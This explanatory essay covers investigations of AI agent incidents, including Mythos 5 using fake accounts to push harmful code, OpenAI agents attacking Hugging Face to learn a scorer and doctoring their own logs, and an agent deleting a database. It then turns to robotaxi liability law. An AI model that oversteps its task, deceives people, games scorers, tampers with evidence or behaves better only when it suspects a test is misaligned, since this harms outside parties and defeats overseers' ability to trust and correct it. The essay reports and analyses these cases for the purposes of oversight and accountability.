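The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, replayed a July 2026 incident to find out why a model had misbehaved.

UK AISI had been running a cybersecurity exercise with internet access switched on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Nine of those were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted harmful code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed. The model had described the maintainer as a "persona", as though they were part of the exercise.

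If the model had sincerely misunderstood, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in four steps:

1. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's growing record with a summary that the model writes. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code.
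2. They replaced words that wrongly implied a simulation, then added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator made up the outside world's responses, so that nothing reached the internet.
4. In separate runs, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

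Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. With all 16 clarifications in place, it attacked in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate above roughly 88%. Yet after about four clarifications, when asked directly, it usually answered correctly that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the task. Only adding a section that ordered it not to attack made a large difference, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

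An interview alone would have misled the investigators, because the model gave the right answer when asked what it thought of the attack but still attacked when given the task.

The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many real developers have. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it really was 2026. All of these arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on, whereas ordinary carelessness would presumably have produced some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that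 training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish tasks, but they could not test this without access to the training records.

The replays begin when the model is already about to submit the code, so they are good evidence of why it did not stop but weaker evidence of why it started in some runs and not others.

### What a replay cannot settle

The reasons a model gives for an action may not be what caused it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, and that it is unclear how anyone could verify either. This problem affects the explanation for the attack rate but not the rate itself, which comes from counting actions.

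The answers also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, in separate runs, they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

A replay also has to be realistic enough that the model does not treat it as a test, and newer models' outputs more often mention being tested. In a wider test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5's outputs mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, compared with far more for the newer Claude models. The newer models may be better behaved, or they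 may behave better only when they detect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main replay results. This is likely to become a bigger obstacle, since such statements have become more common with each recent OpenAI model.

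Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence, even if the model says everything is simulated, because Mythos 5 said a real person was simulated. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine the evidence. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

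| Subject | What METR had | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' messages | More than 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents had set up without permission | A small share of the activity was missing. |
| The agents' reasoning | About 1,300 unedited transcripts | There was too much to read, so METR relied on AI agents that it calls often unreliable. |
| Scope | Mostly 7 to 13 July | METR did not examine earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's own inquiry. |
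| Publication | Its own conclusions | OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. |

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

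METR's main contribution was its conclusion about motive, which was that the agents mainly wanted to learn how a cybersecurity test's automatic scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave an early account in which they wanted to steal the test's answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of an unnoticed fault in the test. They soon found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as METR knows, no such check existed. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks.

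Locking up the answers would not have removed this motive, because the agents already had a way to get them. Repairing the impossible tasks would have removed much of it, just as a working exit stopped Anthropic's research model.

In Ezell and colleagues' terms, METR had good evidence about the agents' reasoning and context but little about system factors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its own training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. METR did not check this, because OpenAI's report was outside its scope. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's account quotes almost none of the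 models' reasoning, so readers cannot check its interpretation.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wants companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access the NTSB has. The NTSB can subpoena evidence and publishes its findings without the company's approval. METR could see only what OpenAI chose to share, although OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts after METR complained of gaps.

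In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had also interfered with the evidence by making it look in places as though it had run a different command from the real one. METR found this only on a small scale, but a flight recorder would be much less useful if the crew could edit it. Logs of an agent's actions need to come from a system that the agent cannot reach.

### Who writes the record

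Companies also write the descriptions of self-driving crashes in the federal files. Jang used a language model to read those descriptions for a study of crash types, and compared the results with the points of contact coded on the same forms. The codes showed 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck another vehicle. The model identified only 7 of them, although Jang had told it to go by the contact points alone. Relying on the descriptions would have cut the share of crashes in which the automated car struck another vehicle from 10.7% to 4.1%.

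Some of these errors may be the model's own, and 26 crashes is a small number. But the descriptions also leave out facts that would make a crash look more serious. Jang had the model judge whether a reasonable person would report each crash to the police, then looked for crashes it had judged not worth reporting because the description omitted something recorded elsewhere on the form.

| Fact recorded on the form | Crashes | Dismissed, with the fact missing from the description |
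|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Airbag went off | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Police agency named | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

These omissions need not be dishonest, since the writer may see no need to repeat what is on the form. They still affect research that relies on the descriptions, such as Teoh and colleagues' count of crashes in which a Waymo was the main contributor. The companies also fill in the coded fields, but a yes-or-no question about airbags leaves less room for a favourable account.

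A model's written reasoning is likewise the operator's own account. Anthropic's reviewing model flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions without the accompanying explanations.

Companies can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents and found three break-ins. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious.

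## Who is legally responsible when the driver is the manufacturer's product?

A driver who runs a red light may face a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of their licence. The car's manufacturer is seldom responsible unless something on the car broke. With a robotaxi, the same company typically supplies the driving and is responsible for the car, so laws that distinguish the driver from the manufacturer need a new way to assign responsibility.

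### Vehicles, drivers and crash suits

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. NHTSA sets safety standards for new cars, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them, and the agency tests some cars and can order recalls. States write the traffic laws, license drivers and suspend the licenses of bad drivers.

After a crash, an injured person usually sues the driver for negligence, meaning a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. If the car caused the crash, the victim can sue the manufacturer under product liability law, but has to show that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the injury.

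Negligence is usually easier to prove than a design defect. Jurors know how people ought to drive, and most can tell from a video whether a driver should have stopped. A product case needs expert witnesses because few jurors can judge whether a braking system was well designed.

### A driver that is a piece of equipment

In November 2015 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, asked NHTSA how the federal standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google wanted to leave the controls out because passengers might use them to override the software. The federal rules defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, so no one in Google's car met the definition.

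NHTSA (2016) replied in February that it would treat the software as the driver, defining the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It also described the software as motor vehicle equipment. Drivers and equipment had previously belonged to different branches of the law.

NHTSA's letter gave Google less than it wanted. One standard required a foot control for the brakes. A car driven by software could not meet that requirement, so NHTSA would have to rewrite the standard or grant an exemption. Another standard required certain controls to be within the driver's reach. NHTSA agreed that software could operate them but had no test to confirm that it did. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) quotes the transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, as saying that manufacturers still had the burden of proving safety.

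NHTSA was interpreting vehicle standards for one design, so the letter did not settle who gets a ticket or who pays after a crash. But manufacturers must keep their vehicles free of safety defects, so if the driver is equipment, as the letter reasoned, a bad driving habit can be a defect. Waymo could therefore recall its cars for passing school buses, a remedy that doesn't exist for human drivers.

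### Britain separates the software from the service

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must make rules that give every authorised vehicle an "authorised self-driving entity". This is a company of good repute and sound finances with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to drive safely and legally. Ministers can also license "no-user-in-charge operators", companies that detect and deal with problems on journeys where nobody in the car can take over. (In this phrase "operator" means the company overseeing the trip, not whatever is driving.)

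If robotaxis stalled at dark traffic lights, the self-driving entity would be responsible if the cause was their software, and the licensed company would be responsible if too few remote staff were on duty. One business could presumably hold both roles.

Some self-driving cars will still need a person ready to take over. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. They must still be sober and licensed. They lose the protection if they tamper with the car to use the feature where it isn't authorised, and they can still be prosecuted for unpaid tolls or for walking away from a badly parked car.

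The protection also ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. But the Act provides for users who miss the request. Ministers must make rules to ensure, as far as practicable, that users can perceive the request and have enough time to respond, that the car gives a further alert, and that it copes safely if nobody responds. If the car fails to cope safely, the protection still covers the user for what results.

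After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the employee who had been supervising the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The British protection would not have covered that employee. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, and monitoring was the employee's job.

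Ministers must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than matching the average driver. A minister can suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, or while officials investigate a suspected one.

A company that withholds or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and the individual it nominated as responsible for that information can also be guilty. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if someone dies or suffers serious injury in the kind of incident that the information would have warned about. These offences make it riskier for a company to hide its errors.

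Most of this is not yet in operation. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and a consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS, puts full implementation in the second half of 2027. The government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* leaves the details of authorisation to a later consultation.

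The part of the Act on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). London's first robotaxi service did not use these permits. Its cars, run by the British company Wayve with Uber, have ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026).

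### Germany, California, Texas and the EU

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes but need not watch it continuously. The vehicle's owner must compensate victims up to a legal limit, whoever was at fault, and must also insure the supervisor.

A German supervisor who wrongly told a car that it could pass a school bus would have breached a personal legal duty. That duty gives the supervisor a reason to take care, but it also tempts investigators to stop at the supervisor's error, as in the person approach. The compulsory insurance at least keeps the cost from falling on one employee.

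California requires manufacturers of driverless cars to hold a permit. Until July 2026, police who saw a driverless car commit a moving violation had no driver to ticket. The state then introduced a "notice of noncompliance" as part of the wider rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). An officer can leave the notice in the car, hand it to the manufacturer's representative at the scene or send it to the manufacturer.

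Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. The same law bars cities and other local bodies from regulating automated vehicles, which helps explain why Austin's schools had to ask Waymo to keep its cars away. Under a 2025 law, companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver now also need a permit from the state's motor vehicle department, which can suspend or revoke it.

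The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products in general, regardless of who counts as the driver. It treats software as a product, so a victim can claim for a software defect without proving that anyone was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update under its control. If a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

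| Law | Who answers | What they stand to lose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The self-driving entity and the licensed company overseeing the trip | Authorisation or licence; prison for individuals over safety information | Partly in force; the rest expected in 2027 |
| German law on autonomous driving | The owner for harm done; the supervisor and manufacturer for their own duties | Compensation | In force since July 2021 |
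| California regulations | The manufacturer holding the permit | All or part of the permit | Notices in use since 1 July 2026 |
| Texas laws of 2017 and 2025 | The system's owner for traffic law; the company holding the authorisation | Fines; the authorisation | In force, with the permit required since 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | Compensation | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

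### One collision under three rules

American scholars disagree about how to compensate crash victims. Suppose a robotaxi turns left across the path of an oncoming cyclist because its software underestimated the bicycle's speed. The cyclist breaks a leg and has $80,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman propose that the law recognise a "computer driver" that owes the same duty of care as a human one. If it drives in a way that would be negligent for a person, the manufacturer pays. The cyclist's lawyer can play the video and ask whether a competent driver would have turned, and nobody has to examine the software. If the cyclist had no front light and the jury assigns them 20% of the blame, the manufacturer pays the remaining 80%, which is $64,000.

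Under product liability, the cyclist has to show that the software was defective, which in many states means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The cyclist's lawyer would need engineers to study the code, the training data and the crash logs, and the company's own engineers would dispute their findings. If this work costs $150,000, the case is not worth bringing.

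In 2019, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, law professors at Virginia and Stanford, proposed a different system for when automated cars become common. Manufacturers would pay into a fund that compensates people injured in the operation of those cars, and the fund would largely replace lawsuits. The cyclist would have to show only that a covered car was involved and how serious the injury was.

The choice of rule matters most when a crash does not resemble a human error.

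| Crash | Human-driver standard | Product liability | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car turns in front of a cyclist whom any competent driver would have seen. | Company pays | Company pays if the cyclist can prove a defect | Fund pays |
| In thick fog, the radar detects a cyclist whom no human could have seen, and the software discards the reading. | Company probably doesn't pay | Company pays if a better design was feasible | Fund pays |
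| A cyclist swerves into the side of the car, and no driver or machine could have avoided it. | Company doesn't pay | Company doesn't pay | Fund pays |

The human-driver standard works well when a strange error has a familiar result. Explaining the flaw in the tracking software at Tempe took a federal investigation, but a jury would need to know only that an attentive driver would probably have braked. The standard fails in the fog case, where the machine had an ability that people lack but didn't use it. Letting victims bring both kinds of claim would cover that case without making every injured cyclist pay for a software audit.

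A reader of Koopman's article on the school-bus cases asked whether automated cars are worth having if they save many lives overall but do worse in a few rare situations. They may well be, but it doesn't follow that the company should escape paying for the bad cases. A careful driver with 30 clean years still owes compensation for one careless turn. If a company's fleet causes three negligent crashes over a distance in which human drivers would cause ten, the company pays about 30% of what those drivers would have paid, so it still keeps most of the benefit of being safe.

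The fund is the best rule for victims but produces the least information about crashes, since nobody has to establish what went wrong. It could also weaken manufacturers' incentive to prevent crashes if they all paid the same rate per mile. Charging each company according to its own claims would restore much of that incentive.

### What a $300 ticket does to a company

Under a city ordinance, Austin's school district mails citations from its school-bus cameras to the vehicle's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. For a Waymo, the owner is Waymo LLC, so the district doesn't have to decide who was driving. Each citation costs $300, so the 25 up to early March came to $7,500, probably less than the cost of paying one engineer to study the problem for a month.

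San Francisco has tried fines on a larger scale. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets and $957,008 in fines between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, or about $115 a ticket and $1,700 a day. Tickets rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026. Growth in Waymo's service may explain the increase, but the fines clearly didn't stop the illegal parking. A company can treat fines of that size as a fee for stopping where its passengers want to get out.

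A $300 fine hurts most drivers, who also learn from it that they did something wrong. For a company, the information may matter more than the money, if it reaches the engineers. California's notices rely on that information. The California DMV's memo to the industry, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), sets no fine but requires the company to forward each notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous.

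The department then investigates and decides what the company must fix, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company can't fix it, according to The Washington Times (2026). KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes "incremental enforcement actions" for repeated or severe violations. One weakness is that the company itself delivers the notice that serves as evidence against it. It risks its permit if it doesn't, but the department would have to learn of the missing notice some other way.

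Recalls cost a robotaxi company much less than they cost an ordinary carmaker. A carmaker has to contact thousands of owners and pay dealers to do the repair. A robotaxi company updates its own cars, and in the school-bus case Waymo had finished the update before it decided on the recall. The recall still created a public record and let NHTSA ask a year later whether the remedy had worked.

Losing permission to drive somewhere hurts a company far more. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving immediately ended part of its service, and the ban will last until the company produces evidence that satisfies the state.

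### Licence points for a fleet

Koopman suggests a points system that would take a fleet off the road after repeated violations, much as a person can lose their licence. He proposed it because state regulators had imposed no visible consequence on Waymo. Texas has since begun requiring a permit, which the state can revoke.

License points are hard to apply to a fleet. California can suspend a driver who collects four points in a year. In autumn 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, about as much as 8,000 people driving 13,000 miles a year each. If the four-point limit applied to the whole fleet, all of its cars would probably be off the road within days. If the state multiplied the limit by 8,000, it would be 32,000 points a year, and 25 school-bus violations would not bring the fleet close to suspension.

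The state could instead compare the number of violations of one kind with the number of chances to commit them. Suppose human drivers illegally pass one stopped school bus in 1,000, and a fleet meets 10,000 stopped buses in a semester. A fleet as good as human drivers would commit about 10 violations. If the limit is 20, that fleet would reach it by chance about once in 290 semesters. A fleet five times worse than human drivers would be on course for 50 violations and usually reach the limit before mid-semester. It would then have to stay off the road when school buses are running until it could show that it had fixed the problem.

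Such a system needs reliable counts of the stopped buses the cars encounter. Austin's cameras don't supply these, so the state would probably have to rely on the company's own records.

Koopman also suggests federal tests of how automated cars behave around school buses, red lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. These would in effect add a driving test to the vehicle standard. He acknowledges that passing would not prove a car safe, but the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall if a car that had passed later broke the same rules.

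### Does one company in every role fix more?

When people drive, the person who bears the consequences of an error can rarely change the conditions that led to it, just as a pilot who confuses two levers can't redesign the cockpit. A robotaxi company bears the consequences of its software's errors and can also rewrite the software, move the pick-up points or close a route. Proponents of the system approach have long wanted the consequences of errors to fall on someone who can make such changes.

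A company's incentive to fix a flaw depends on how many victims can collect compensation. Suppose a flaw causes 20 crashes a year, each doing $1 million of harm, and the company could prevent them by avoiding certain streets, which would cost it $8 million a year in lost fares. If every victim gets full compensation, the flaw costs the company $20 million a year, so it avoids the streets. If only one victim in four can prove a case, the flaw costs it $5 million a year, and letting the crashes continue is cheaper. Rules that make claims easier to prove therefore lead companies to fix more flaws.

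The objection is that the robotaxi company then judges its own errors. It holds the logs, writes the crash reports and initially decides whether a fault deserves a recall. When Austin ISD demanded a pause during school-bus hours, Waymo decided whether to comply, relying on its own assessment of its fix. Human drivers also give self-serving accounts of their crashes, but the other driver's lawyer can inspect the car without their cooperation.

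Merging the roles of driver and manufacturer probably does more good than harm when outsiders can see the evidence. Otherwise, a company may find it cheaper to dispute a flaw than to fix it. The British offences and the EU presumption both make hiding evidence riskier, but neither has had a real test on a driverless car. Austin's cameras have had a real test, and they work whether or not the company cooperates.

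### Agents with several parents

Several companies usually share control over what an AI agent does, whereas a robotaxi company decides both how its software drives and where it may go. Anthropic made the model that deleted PocketOS's database, Cursor built the agent around it, Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS's founder created the access token and set the task. Each could have prevented the deletion, and each can blame the others. The developer shapes an agent's behaviour while the business using it often sets the permissions, so the incentive to fix the system is also divided.

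Courts and legislators have begun to reject the defence that an AI system, rather than the company behind it, is responsible for harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and dismissed the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves open how developers and users should divide liability.

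The EU directive won't fill much of this gap. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers injury, damaged property and lost private data. A business whose agent wiped its customer records would therefore have to rely on its contracts, and software contracts often limit what the supplier owes.

The Widen and Koopman standard could extend to some of these cases. A court could ask whether a competent database administrator would have deleted a live volume to fix a login error, and the answer is plainly no. But the court would still need a rule for who is legally responsible for the agent's actions. That question is simpler for a robotaxi because one company runs the service.

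In OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the same company built the models, ran the agents and gave them their tasks. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against conditions that endanger the public. It seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and, according to Boone's (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, to give up any profits from them.

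Bonta's argument is close to the system approach. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew that its models could be deceptive and destructive, removed safeguards while testing them, and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. He also says it missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

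A public nuisance claim fits the case because Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer, and because the state doesn't have to show which of several hundred agents did what. When Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, it alleged negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

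OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The company also says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Those steps could matter in court, because a plaintiff in a nuisance case asks a judge to end a danger, and OpenAI can argue that it has already dealt with this one.

The two sides also disagree about evidence. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which describe selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI told Boone it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. METR's investigators could see and publish only what OpenAI allowed, whereas a judge can order the company to hand over its records.
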